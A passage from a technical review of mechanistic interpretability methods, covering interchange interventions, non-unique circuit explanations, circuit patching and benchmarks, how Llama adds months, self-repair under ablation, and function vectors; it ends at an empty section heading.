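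In 2024, Tigges and others reported a DAS direction for sentiment that scored 109.8% at a set of positions where whole-state patching scores exactly 100%. When Tanyel and Ayvaz re-ran the code, they got 114.7%, with a confidence interval from 85.0% to 137.4%. Because that interval includes 100%, the result doesn't establish that the direction has a larger effect than the whole state.

A direction can be genuine even if its ratio is above 1. In GPT-2, the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine had a larger effect than the whole state there (140.7% against 123.6%). We can also train a direction to match the reference, so a ratio near 1 doesn't prove that the direction is right. The reference itself can be too low if the network spreads a variable over three or more parts of the sentence.

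Whole-state patching is a suitable reference only if the predicted answer is the source's own answer. In RAVEL, a swap must transfer one attribute from the source and leave the others unchanged, so a method that outperforms whole-state patching may have separated the attributes.

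## When several causal models fit, or one fits only some inputs

An interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100% shows that a causal model fits a network on the swaps tested, but other causal models may fit equally well. An IIA of 80% could mean that the causal model fails at random, or that it is exactly right for most inputs and wrong for the rest.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

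Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks so small that they could try nearly every explanation of a certain kind. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. Several algorithms build XOR from simpler logic gates. One computes "A or B" and "A and B", and answers 1 if the first is true and the second is false. Another computes "A but not B" and "B but not A", and answers 1 if either is true.

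The researchers first looked for circuits by deleting some of the neurons and connections and running what was left as a separate network. They found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate whose values match the neuron's activations. The circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 each.

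They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm as distributed alignment search (DAS) does. They took two algorithms for XOR, matched their inner variables with sets of neurons in every possible way, and tested each match with interchange interventions. They found 159 matches with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%, including at least one for each algorithm.

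As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match. The rival algorithms here fit ordinary neurons, without the very flexible alignment maps that Sutter and colleagues needed to make rivals fit.

Some of this variety is harmless. A circuit and the same circuit with one useless connection count as two circuits. Méloux and colleagues also treat the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, although a network that passes a variable from one layer to the next holds it in both. Two different algorithms can also both score 100%, which is more troubling.

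XOR is also an undemanding test because its four inputs (apart from some added noise) give only 16 pairs of base and source. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, but only up to four gates. They still found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network with a harder task, distinguishing handwritten zeros from ones.

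In pretrained language models, *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of a small group of neurons thought to be responsible for an answer. Alternative explanations were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

A perfect score for a causal model with "same" as a stored variable therefore doesn't establish that the vector account is correct. The researcher must also fit the rival causal models at the same sites, with the same kind of alignment map, and find swaps on which they fail. If the rivals pass too, the swaps don't distinguish between the models. Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the simplest explanation didn't resolve such cases.

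One response is that we don't need a unique explanation as long as the one we have lets us predict and control the network. Wu and colleagues defended DAS partly on these grounds in their reply to Makelov and colleagues. This is reasonable for someone who wants to steer a model, but it can't settle a dispute about how the model holds a concept. Having several explanations may also cause practical problems because, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out, explanations that fit the same data equally well can give different predictions for new inputs. If we can find those inputs, testing the network on them could distinguish between the explanations.

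### IIA depends only on the predicted output

Suppose a language model answers multiple-choice questions, and our causal model has one inner variable, the position of the correct option. One algorithm finds this position by checking the options in order, and another by comparing them all at once. Both find the same position for every question, so they predict the same output for every swap and always have the same IIA.

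In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Muratore and Mathis (2026) object that DAS requires researchers to write a complete algorithm but uses only the outputs it predicts. The algorithm's structure can still affect those outputs. In the equality task, storing w and storing "w = x" led to different predictions, so swaps could distinguish them. But IIA can't detect a structural difference that never changes a predicted output.

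Muratore and Mathis replace the algorithm with what they call a semantic program, which consists of a list of possible answers, one for each value of the variable, and a rule for which answer a swap should produce. One of their prompts says that coconuts are brown, asks what colour they are, and lists four colours labelled X, C, P and A. The list of answers is these four labels in order. The rule is that the base's answer should become the label in the same position as the source's correct option, so if that option is fourth, the base's answer should become A.

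The training target comes from the network itself, so the researcher doesn't have to provide the correct answers. Suppose the network gives the fourth label a probability of 0.70 on the source and each of the other three 0.05. Rescaled to add up to 1, these become 0.82 and 0.06. Training then adjusts the subspace until a swap gives the base's own labels the same probabilities.

With the same data and amount of training, the method performed about as well as DAS on tasks from the MIB benchmark but worse at separating attributes on RAVEL. Its main advantage is on inputs the network gets wrong. Muratore and Mathis trained subspaces on science questions, about 80% of which Gemma-2-2B answers correctly. In the 111 test pairs where the model got the source question wrong, swapping the subspace transferred the model's wrong answer 85.9% of the time, compared with 72.1% for a subspace trained on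 the correct answers. This makes sense because a swap should transfer what the model computed, whether or not it was right.

However, the method doesn't resolve ties. It doesn't specify an algorithm, so it doesn't explain how the network finds the position, and Muratore and Mathis acknowledge that the subspace needn't be unique. It also saves little work for some variables. For example, to list the possible answers for the carry in addition, someone has to work out the sum with and without the carry.

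One of their experiments shows that a variable can explain some prompts better than others. They trained subspaces on questions with letters as labels, then tested them on questions with digits. Swapping from a question with digits into one with letters worked 92–96% of the time. Swaps into questions with digits worked only 45–49% of the time, although the model answers 95% of such questions correctly. The model seems to use something besides these subspaces when the labels are digits.

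### Combining causal models

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that exact causal abstraction is all or nothing, which makes partial explanations hard to reason about. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) can measure partial fit, but a single average doesn't show which inputs a causal model explains.

Pîslar and colleagues ran into this problem with their GPT-2 small network that adds three numbers, X, Y and Z. The causal model that stores only the finished sum fits every layer but doesn't describe the steps that lead to it. In the middle layers, the causal models that store one number or the sum of two had only intermediate scores. The researchers suggest that the network represents different quantities for different inputs at the same layer.

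They therefore combine several causal models into one, which uses a different model depending on the input. In their illustration, the combined model adds X and Y first when X is at most 3, adds Y and Z first when X is 4 to 6, and adds all three at once when X is larger. They measure two things:

- Faithfulness is the IIA.
- Strength is the share of inputs assigned to a causal model that makes some claim about intermediate steps.

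If we assign every input to the finished-sum model, faithfulness is perfect but strength is zero. Assigning them all to the model that adds X and Y first raises strength to 100%, but many swaps fail.

To find a good compromise, the researchers set a minimum IIA. For each causal model, they test swaps between all pairs of inputs, rank the inputs by how often their swaps succeed, and add them to a group one by one for as long as the group's IIA stays above the minimum. They assign the largest group to its causal model, then repeat the process with the remaining inputs.

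At layer 7 of the addition network, combined models covered more inputs than single ones when the required IIA was high. In a second task, GPT-2 small evaluates logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)", with 64 possible inputs. At layer 10, with a required IIA of 100%, single causal models covered at most half of the inputs, while two of the combinations covered 75% and 88%. With a required IIA of 80%, combining made no difference because each single model already covered every input.

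But 88% coverage is a weaker result than it sounds. Each group's IIA includes only swaps within the group, not swaps between groups. The search also uses the swap results to choose the groups, and the inputs in a group don't need to have anything in common. Even if the failures were random, such a search would find some groups with few failures.

### Sorting the inputs into buckets

*Bucketing the Good Apples* reduces the risk of selecting lucky inputs by checking whether the grouping extends to new ones. The method has four steps:

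1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Find a site for the variable, using DAS or whole-state patching.
3. Draw a graph in which each input is a point, and connect two inputs if swaps in both directions give the predicted output. Then search for a large "bucket" in which at least 98% of pairs are connected.
4. Train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to.

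In the first test, GPT-2 small learned to compute (o₁ and o₂) or o₃, where each o is a simple comparison between two tokens. The researchers started with the crude hypothesis that a certain site at layer 7 stores the final answer. This hypothesis had an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of about 78%. In the bucket of inputs where it worked, "o₁ and o₂" was always false, so the answer was simply o₃. This suggests that the site stores only o₃.

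We can check this explanation against the score. Suppose the site stores only o₃, and o₁, o₂ and o₃ are independent and each true half the time. "o₁ and o₂" is then true for a quarter of inputs, so it has the same value in the base and the source for 10 of every 16 pairs. On those pairs, every swap gives the predicted answer. On the other 6, swapping o₃ gives the predicted answer only if o₃ is true in the source, which happens half the time. The expected IIA is therefore

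(10 + 3) ÷ 16 = 81%,

close to what the researchers measured.

They then made "o₁ and o₂" a separate variable and found a site for it with a nearly perfect IIA. They repeated the procedure at an earlier site and separated out o₁. They concluded that the network computes (o₁ and o₂) or o₃, rather than the equivalent formula (o₁ or o₃) and (o₂ or o₃). Finding "o₁ and o₂" supports this, but given the results of Méloux and colleagues, ruling out the second formula would also require searching for "o₁ or o₃" and "o₂ or o₃" and not finding them.

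In the second test, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct read ten short statements about people filling containers with liquids and answered a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model retrieves the answer by the statement's position in the list. Only 24% of pairs of inputs were connected. The hypothesis held for the first three statements and the last one, but not for the six in between. When the researchers used this rule to sort new inputs, IIA was 90% on those classed as fitting the hypothesis. Sorting with a classifier that used features of the model's activations raised IIA to 98%.

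In the third test, the subspace for a city's language in Llama-3.1-8B had an IIA of only 14.3% on new data. Bucketing found a group of English-speaking cities and a group of Spanish-speaking ones, each with an IIA of about 98%. But swaps between cities with the same language shouldn't change the answer, so a subspace with no effect on the answer would also score high. The good bucket in the second test is better evidence, because it contains many pairs for which the causal model predicts a change.

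### Stopping a test early

An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value if the researcher fixes the number of swaps in advance. But researchers often look at the results while a test is still running, and that chance is higher if they check after, say, every hundred swaps and stop when the result looks good.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes using confidence sequences instead. A 95% confidence sequence gives an interval after every swap, with at least a 95% chance that all of the intervals contain the true value. The researcher can then stop whenever she likes. The simplest version divides the permitted error δ (here 0.05) among all possible stopping points, giving the nth one

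δₙ = 6δ ÷ (π²n²).

These shares add up to δ, however long the test runs. The interval after n swaps is the average score plus or minus

√(ln(2/δₙ) ÷ 2n).

After 2,000 swaps, this bound is 7.0 percentage points. The same kind of bound would have been 3.0 points if the researcher had committed to 2,000 swaps in advance.

A more efficient version works like a series of bets. To test whether the true average could be m, an imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and bets against m on each swap. A swap with score B multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + λ(B − m), where λ sets the size and direction of the bet and is chosen from earlier results. If m is the true average, the bets are fair and the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20, so we can reject m if the gambler reaches 20 dollars. The interval contains every value we haven't rejected, and it shrinks quickly when the scores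 vary little.

Asiaee tested both versions on circuits for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Each circuit's score was the percentage of the model's normal preference for the right name that it restored in a corrupted prompt. A circuit of 13 attention heads averaged 97.2%. The simple version needed 1,875 tests to establish that the true average was at least 90%, while the betting version needed 102.

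With this method, researchers can also concentrate on swaps that seem likely to fail, as long as they give those swaps less weight in the average. If they test many sites and report the best one, they need a further correction, such as dividing δ by the number of sites.

A guarantee applies only to the kind of swap tested. In another experiment, Asiaee removed half of the 512 neurons in one layer of an image classifier and compared the smaller network with the original under matching swaps. The two agreed 99% of the time when each remaining neuron had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%.

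*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes errors caused by limited samples from three other problems: no available explanation fits well, several fit equally well, or the score doesn't measure what the researcher claims. Confidence sequences address only the errors caused by limited samples, so if two rival algorithms both have a true IIA of 99%, more swaps will confirm both.

### Discovering the causal model

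Bucketing can suggest a missing variable, but someone has to propose the first hypothesis and then recognise what the inputs in a bucket have in common. The method of Saulus and colleagues learns hidden factors from low-level measurements without needing a first hypothesis.

Tests of the method used simulated systems with 16 to 128 variables and 3 to 8 factors, where the right answer was known. The training data included the results of interventions as well as ordinary observations. In settings where the factors are theoretically recoverable up to scale and order, the learned factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones.

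However, a method can score well above zero without separating the factors. In one set of these experiments, the true factors still scored 0.64 to 0.70 after a random rotation mixed them together, while the learned factors scored 0.73 to 0.93. The method therefore did better than an arbitrary mixture, but not by much in the weakest cases. When all the relationships were non-linear, the average correlation fell to 0.63, although a measure that allows for non-linear matches gave 0.70 to 0.79.

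Saulus and colleagues also applied the method to five small networks trained to decide whether a number is divisible by 6. A person would probably check divisibility by 2 and by 3. The researchers fitted three factors to the networks' 96 hidden activations and compared the factors with these two properties, using divisibility by unrelated primes such as 5 and 7 as controls. A match would be no stronger evidence than a successful probe, and the comparison requires knowing in advance which properties to look for.

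## Testing whether a circuit computes and uses the variable

Swapping a subspace can show that it carries a variable, but not how the network computes the variable or uses it afterwards. A circuit claim specifies which components write the variable, which components read it, and what rule they compute by. Asiaee distinguishes claims that an algorithm matches a network, which interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) measures, from claims that particular components support a behaviour.

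The standard example is the circuit that Wang and others described in 2023 for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. It contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model finds "Juana" as follows:

1. At the second "Kristi", several heads detect that the name has occurred before.
2. At the last token, S-Inhibition heads read this information and write a signal that steers later heads away from the repeated name (S stands for "subject").
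3. Name Mover heads attend to the remaining name and make the model more likely to predict it. Negative Name Movers have the opposite effect.

The S-Inhibition heads influence the Name Movers by changing the Name Movers' queries. An attention head computes a query at the current position and a key at each earlier position, and attends most strongly to the positions whose keys best match the query.

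### Patching components and paths

The simplest test patches one component at a time. We need a clean prompt, such as the one about the mango, and a corrupted prompt in which Omar gives the mango away, so that no name occurs twice. We run the corrupted prompt but insert one head's output from the clean run. If g is the log odds of "Juana" against "Kristi", the head's effect is

recovery = (g after patching − g corrupted) ÷ (g clean − g corrupted).

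If g is 0 on the corrupted prompt, 4 on the clean one and 1 after patching, the head recovers 25% of the preference. Asiaee restricts this score to the range 0 to 1, so a head that works against the right answer scores 0, the same as a head that does nothing.

Recovery includes every route from the head to the output. A high score for an S-Inhibition head doesn't show that the Name Movers read its signal, because some other component might. Path patching tests a single connection, from a writer A to a reader B. The residual stream is a sum, so we can change A's contribution for B alone:

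new input to B = (B's input on the base) − (A's output on the base) + (A's output on the source).

We keep the components between A and B at their base values, so that A's change affects B only directly. We then let B's new output affect the rest of the network. We can also restrict the change to B's queries, keys or values (the vectors it copies) to test a more precise claim about how B uses A's output.

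### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and others introduced in 2022, tests a whole hypothesis about a circuit at once, whereas patching tests the circuit piece by piece. It replaces everything that shouldn't matter if the hypothesis is true. Suppose we claim that the S-Inhibition heads carry only the order of the names. The model should then still do the task when we replace their outputs with those from any other sentence that has the same order. If the heads also carried the repeated name itself, the replacement would introduce a wrong name and performance would fall. We do the same for the components that feed into these heads, and we replace the outputs of components outside the hypothesis with those from random sentences.

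An interchange intervention usually tests whether a variable's value changes the output as predicted, while causal scrubbing tests whether anything other than that value matters. A hypothesis that every detail of the input matters passes scrubbing trivially, because the only permitted replacement comes from the same input and changes nothing. A good score therefore means little unless the hypothesis allowed many replacements.

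### Ablation, necessity and sufficiency

Ablation replaces a component's output with a value that shouldn't carry the relevant information, such as zero, the component's average output, or its output on another input (resample ablation). To test whether a circuit is necessary for a behaviour, we ablate it and see whether the behaviour disappears; to test whether it is sufficient, we ablate everything else and see whether the behaviour remains.

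Whether a circuit counts as sufficient depends on how the rest of the model is removed, and this choice can change the result considerably. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of GPT-2's average preference for the right name the 26 heads preserve, on a scale where an empty circuit scores 0 and the full model scores 1. The 26 heads scored 0.96 when the other heads' outputs were replaced with their averages, but 0.64 when they were replaced with outputs from sentences with three different names.

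It is hard to show that a component is necessary when a network holds the same information in two places. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) looks for small subspaces that control indirect object identification in six models, at the second mention of the repeated name and at the last token. In five of the models, removing the smallest such subspace at the second mention left a score of 0.76 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance. Removing only the one at the last token left 0.72 to 0.97. Removing both reduced the score to at most 0.55. These models needed at least one of the two subspaces to do the task, but neither was necessary by itself. In GPT-2 small, removing the subspace at the second mention was enough. In some of the other models, removing a larger subspace at a single site was also enough.

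### Joining a circuit to a fitted subspace

To connect a circuit with a subspace found by distributed alignment search (DAS), we can treat the subspace as a possible mediator between writers and output:

1. Patch the writers' inputs from the source, and check that the values in the subspace change to those the causal model predicts.
2. Measure the effect on the output.
3. Repeat the patch while holding the subspace at its base value. If the effect disappears, the writers act through the subspace.
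4. Patch only the subspace into the readers' inputs, leaving other components with the base value, and check that the effect returns.

The share of the effect that passes through the subspace is

1 − (effect with the subspace fixed) ÷ (total effect).

However, a misleading direction can pass the third step. An example is the direction v, halfway between h₁ and h₂, in the three-neuron network of Makelov and colleagues. The network's hidden state is (x, 0, x) and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. If we change x from 1 to 5 but hold the value along v fixed, the hidden state becomes (3, −2, 5) and the output is 2·(−2) + 5 = 1. This is the same output as before the change, so v seems to mediate the whole effect of x. Because the network is linear and swapping v alone has the full effect, the rest of the change must have no effect.

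We can see the problem by patching the writers separately. If we patch only the connection into h₁, the value along v changes but the output stays at 1. If we patch only the connection into h₃, the output rises to 5 but the value along v doesn't change. Knowing which components write the variable therefore gives us evidence that we couldn't get from any swap of the subspace.

### How later work revised the name circuit

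Zhang and colleagues tested whether the 26 heads explain both GPT-2's correct answers and its mistakes. The model chooses the wrong name on only 884 of 100,000 prompts. When the other heads are fixed at their average outputs, the circuit makes the same choice as the model on 99.5% of the prompts it gets right, but on only 15.2% of those it gets wrong. A circuit that always chose the right name would score 100% and 0%, so the 26 heads behave more like a perfect solution to the task than like GPT-2. Circuits found by automated methods also reproduced only 11% to 42% of the errors.

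The researchers then restored omitted heads at particular token positions, for a total of 63 head-position combinations. On new prompts, the larger circuit reproduced 75% of the model's errors, compared with 14% for the original circuit. Random additions of the same kind reproduced at most 41%. The larger circuit reproduced 137 more errors than the original, but it also disagreed with the model on 106 more of the prompts that the model gets right.

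Patching showed what causes many of these errors. Some of the restored heads carry information about the object, such as the bone in "gave a bone to", and this alters what the S-Inhibition heads output. When the researchers patched the altered signal into the original circuit, changing only the Name Movers' queries, the circuit chose the wrong name on 120 of the 137 prompts. Replacing the object information with that for "snack" corrected 107 of the 137 errors, but 68 of those corrections disappeared when the researchers held the S-Inhibition outputs fixed. So most, but not all, of the object's influence passes through these heads.

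*MIB*, the benchmark for interpretability methods, revises the earlier account of what the S-Inhibition heads carry. Its causal model predicts the log odds between the two names from two variables, the position of the repeated name and its identity. Among whole heads, three of the four S-Inhibition heads best matched position and the fourth best matched identity, with mean squared errors of 2.45 and 2.82. Subspaces found with DAS within the heads reduced these errors to 2.20 and 2.08. The circuit therefore carries information about the names' identity as well as their order, and the two variables aren't cleanly separated by head.

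### MIB's two tracks

*MIB* scores the search for circuits and for variables in separate tracks. Both tracks use indirect object identification, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. The variable track also includes cities' attributes from RAVEL. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5-0.5B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

In the circuit track, a method ranks the connections between components, and the benchmark builds circuits of different sizes from the ranking. For each size, it calculates the ratio of the circuit's preference for the right answer to the full model's. One metric is the area under the curve of this ratio against circuit size, which is larger when the circuits do the task well. The other is the area between the curve and 1, which is smaller when the circuits match the model more closely, so zero is the best score. A circuit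 with twice the model's preference for the right answer scores well on the first metric and badly on the second.

Patching every connection in turn is too slow for large models. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying each change in activation by the gradient of the output. A more accurate version, which averages gradients at several points between the two inputs, had the best results overall. For name identification in GPT-2, its circuits had a distance of 0.03 from the full model, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. Exact patching scored 0.02 in GPT-2 but 0.49 in Qwen. It may have done worse in Qwen because it measures connections one at a time and can miss how they act together.

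The variable track uses IIA for every task except name identification. DAS was the best of the original methods, while features from sparse autoencoders did no better than individual neurons. In 2025, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, reported new entries. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over layers:

| Variable | Whole activation | Sparse autoencoder | DAS | Best 2025 entry |
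|---|---|---|---|---|
| City's continent | 53% | 64% | 75% | 84% |
| Position of the correct option | 46% | 58% | 77% | 81% |
| Carry in addition | 35% | 38% | 54% | 53% |

The new entries added non-linear steps to the training of DAS. Arad and colleagues ask for further checks because of what Sutter and colleagues found about non-linear maps. For circuits, combining several scoring methods raised the area under the curve for GPT-2's name task from 1.85 to 2.43. Both figures are far above 1, so these circuits give the right name a much larger advantage than the model does. No method scored best on both circuit metrics. These results date from November 2025, and the leaderboard remained open after them.

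Neither track scores how its results connect to the other's, so a circuit and a subspace could both score well on the same task even if the circuit didn't write to the subspace. The name task comes closest to testing this connection, because *MIB* searches for variables there only in heads from the known circuit.

### How Llama adds months

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) connects a subspace with the components that write it. The paper studies how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" and finds that the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. Language models represent the months in a circle, so Llama could instead have answered by rotating August half a turn. "Six months after" would then be a mapping from one point on the circle to another.

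They used DAS to look for the starting month, the number of months to add and the answer at the last token. Just before the MLP in layer 18, they could swap either input with over 95% accuracy. Just after the MLP, IIA for the starting month fell by about 80 points, and IIA for the answer reached 100%. The results were similar for weekdays, hours and ordinary addition, which suggests that this MLP combines the inputs in all four tasks.

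These subspaces could still hold a month rather than a number, so the researchers patched between tasks, using the subspaces for both. If they hold a number, patching from "6+8=" into a question about months should produce "February". Such patches gave the predicted month about as often as Llama normally answers correctly. In the other direction, patching from "six months after August" into an addition problem should produce "14". None of these patches produced a month, and over 60% gave the predicted sum, counting answers that were too high by exactly 100, such as 114.

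The strongest evidence comes from sums that lead to the same month. Both 3 and 15 correspond to March, but patching them into addition problems produced different numbers, which a subspace that held only "March" couldn't do. Llama gets some months questions wrong, such as "what month is twenty months after October?", where the sum is 30. Patching from the questions it got wrong into an addition problem still produced the correct sum 63% of the time. In those cases, Llama had apparently added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month.

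The sum is stored as a set of angles. For each period T, the number n has the angle 2πn/T, so numbers that differ by a multiple of T have the same angle. With T = 10, the angle gives the last digit. Linear probes trained on addition recovered angles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. These periods suit decimal numbers rather than cycles of twelve months or seven days. When the researchers changed the angles during questions about months, weekdays and hours, the answers moved towards the new sums. But they had to make the angles' components ten times larger than normal, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence from patching between tasks.

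They then looked for the neurons that write the sum. A neuron in an MLP always writes along the same direction, so its weights show how much of its output lies in the answer's subspace. In layer 18, they chose the 28 neurons most strongly aligned with this subspace, about 0.2% of the MLP. Setting these neurons to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Setting all the other neurons in that MLP to zero reduced it only to 86%. So within this layer, the 28 neurons are necessary for most of the model's accuracy and nearly sufficient for it.

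The neurons also reveal much of the rule. They form groups by period, and each group writes to the plane that holds the angle for its period. For "four hours after 18:00", the outputs of the period-10 neurons add up to a vector whose angle represents 2, the last digit of 22. Each neuron multiplies two numbers. In the tasks with months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons have one number that depends on the starting point and another that depends on the amount to add. Two neurons have a period of 2 and distinguish odd sums from even ones. Without them, Llama gives more probability to neighbouring answers, which have the wrong parity.

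The subspaces and the patches between tasks show that Llama holds the sum as a vector before converting it into a month, but they don't show which components did the adding. The work on the 28 neurons is evidence about the mechanism because it identifies neurons that write the sum and a rule for computing it. The ablation results are independent evidence, but the neurons' alignment with the subspace isn't, because the researchers used it to choose the neurons. Patching in the neurons' activations from a source prompt while holding the sum's subspace fixed would test the link more directly. Feucht and colleagues leave open how later layers turn 14 into February, so the components that read the sum are still unidentified. Addition by angles would help explain why researchers have struggled to find a stored carry in the same model.

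### When other components compensate

Ablation can underestimate a component's contribution if other components change in response. When Wang and others ablated GPT-2's Name Movers, backup heads began to copy the right name, and the Negative Name Movers lowered its logit less. Researchers have since observed similar effects, known as self-repair, in other models.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much of self-repair comes from components that oppose the ablated one even when nothing is ablated, rather than from a reserve that switches on after damage. Suppose a head adds 10 to the log odds of the right answer, and a later component responds by subtracting 4. Ablating the head also removes the opposition, so the log odds fall by only 6. That is the correct total effect of removing the head, but the head's direct contribution is 10. To measure the direct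 contribution, we have to keep the later component at its normal value, as path patching does.

To separate constant opposition from a reserve, Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of the intervention. They used pairs of true and false statements in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the preference for the right verdict. If such a neuron has the activation a on one statement and a′ on its partner, then setting it to v amounts to a dose of

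λ = (v − (a + a′)/2) ÷ ((a − a′)/2).

The dose is 1 in a normal run, 0 halfway between the two activations, and −1 when the neuron has its partner's value. A reserve should do nothing until the dose falls far enough and then switch on, whereas constant opposition should weaken proportionally as the dose falls. Of the 81 later components that the neurons could influence, 68 made contributions that changed with the dose, and 52 of these opposed the neurons. Straight lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ fairly well. In GPT-2's name circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same rule, and all seven were opponents.

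The straight lines are evidence against a sudden switch, though Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that another smooth curve might also fit. They studied one main task and chose components that write words related to truth or falsehood, so they can't say how common such opposition is in general. Three of the ten heads in the name circuit also didn't fit, so there may be other kinds of self-repair.

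The dose also shows why zero is a risky replacement value. Patching from the partner statement always gives a dose of −1, which is a full swap. If a neuron has activations of 3 and 1 on the two statements, setting it to zero gives a dose of −2. If the activations are 2.1 and 1.9, setting it to zero gives a dose of −20.

This affects the result for Llama's 28 neurons, which the researchers ablated by setting them to zero. One of the two parity neurons always has a negative activation, so zero is outside its normal range. Some of the fall in accuracy from 95% to 24% may come from unusual activations rather than the loss of the sum. The reverse test is harder to explain this way, because Llama kept most of its accuracy when the researchers set all the other neurons in that MLP to zero.

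## Vectors that stand for relations and functions

The 28 neurons in Llama write a value, the sum of two numbers, but a network must also represent which operation to perform. If a prompt lists pairs of opposites and ends with "big", some part of the network must carry the information that the answer should be an antonym. In 2023, one paper found a vector that makes a network apply a relation, and another found a matrix that approximates the relation itself.

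### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, began with a simple experiment on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They gave it prompts with examples of antonyms, averaged its activations at the last token of layer 12, and added the average to prompts that contained a new word and no examples. The model then produced the antonym 24% of the time. To find a more effective vector, they looked for the attention heads that supply it:

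1. Give the model 100 prompts, each with ten examples of a task, and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers in the prompts so that the examples no longer illustrate anything. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and record how much the probability of the right answer rises.
3. Average this rise over many prompts and tasks, and keep the ten heads with the highest averages (out of 448 in GPT-J).
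4. For each task, add up the average outputs of these ten heads. The sum is the function vector.
5. Add the function vector to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the network.

The ten heads are the same for every task, so function vectors differ only in the heads' average outputs. Unlike an interchange intervention, step 5 adds to the base's activation without removing anything.

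The table gives GPT-J's average accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and French translations. The averages include only words that GPT-J gets right when given ten correct examples.

| Added to GPT-J | Shuffled examples | No examples |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39% | 6% |
| Average activation | 80% | 10% |
| Function vector | 91% | 58% |

The vectors also work in ordinary sentences. After the words "The word 'x' means", GPT-J gave the antonym of x 1.5% of the time by itself and 55% of the time with the antonym vector.

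A function vector does more than add a fixed offset between words, like the one that takes "king" to "queen". Antonyms show this, because an offset v that took "big" to "small" would also have to take "small" to "big", so 2v would be zero. Adding the vector in the last layers also has almost no effect, though a simple offset should still work there.

Alternatively, the vector may work by making a certain kind of word more likely. The vector for capital cities favours words such as "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris". To test this explanation, Todd and colleagues built new vectors that favour the same words by the same amounts. For antonyms, a vector that matched the 100 most favoured words scored only 5%, against 48% for the original. For capitals, the matched vector scored 58%, against 83% for the original, so favouring the right kind of word may explain much of that vector's effect.

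Todd and colleagues conclude that a function vector triggers a computation without performing it, much as a line of code can call a function defined elsewhere. On this reading, the vector is a label for the relation, and the components that respond to the label implement the mapping.

Some of these vectors can be combined to make a vector for a new task. One combination adds the vector for "copy the last item" to the vector for "capital of the first country in a list" and subtracts the vector for "copy the first item". With the resulting vector, GPT-J named the capital of the last country 60% of the time, compared with 32% when given ten examples of that task. The same arithmetic failed for translating the last word into French, with 6% accuracy compared with 45% from examples.

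### What a fixed vector leaves out

*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) divides these heads into writers, which support the correct answer, and cancellers, which work against it. The paper identified the two groups on one type of rule and ablated them while the model followed another. In a model with 410 million parameters, ablating the writers lowered the score for the correct label by 0.26, and ablating the cancellers raised it by 0.33. Ablating both groups together changed the score by only 0.06, which was not significantly different from zero, so testing the heads only as a group would have suggested that they hardly matter. In a model with 1 billion parameters, the writers dominated.

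The selection of heads also depends on the shuffled prompts. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) does not use shuffled prompts, and instead chooses the heads whose outputs differ most from their predicted average behaviour. This method needs one run per prompt, and at least seven of the ten chosen heads stay the same when the prompts change.

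A more basic limit is that the same vector is added for every input. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) uses a simplified one-layer transformer to argue that adding a task vector can produce only maps of rank one. Such a map sends every input to a multiple of a single vector u. If it takes x to y and y back to x, then x and y are both multiples of u. Applying the map twice must return x, so y can only be x or −x.

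The prediction held in Llama-7B. The model often handled tasks that run in both directions when given examples, but with a task vector it confused the two kinds of input and scored about 50%, which is chance. Yet the antonym vector works, even though antonyms also run in both directions. The theory may be able to explain this if opposites behave roughly like negations, but a real transformer also has many more layers than the theory assumes.

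*Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing a model's activations with and without examples in the prompt and trying to predict the difference. A fixed vector predicts the difference poorly because the effect of the examples varies with the last word of the prompt. The prediction has to be a function of that word, which is closer to a mapping than to a label.

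### Relations as affine maps

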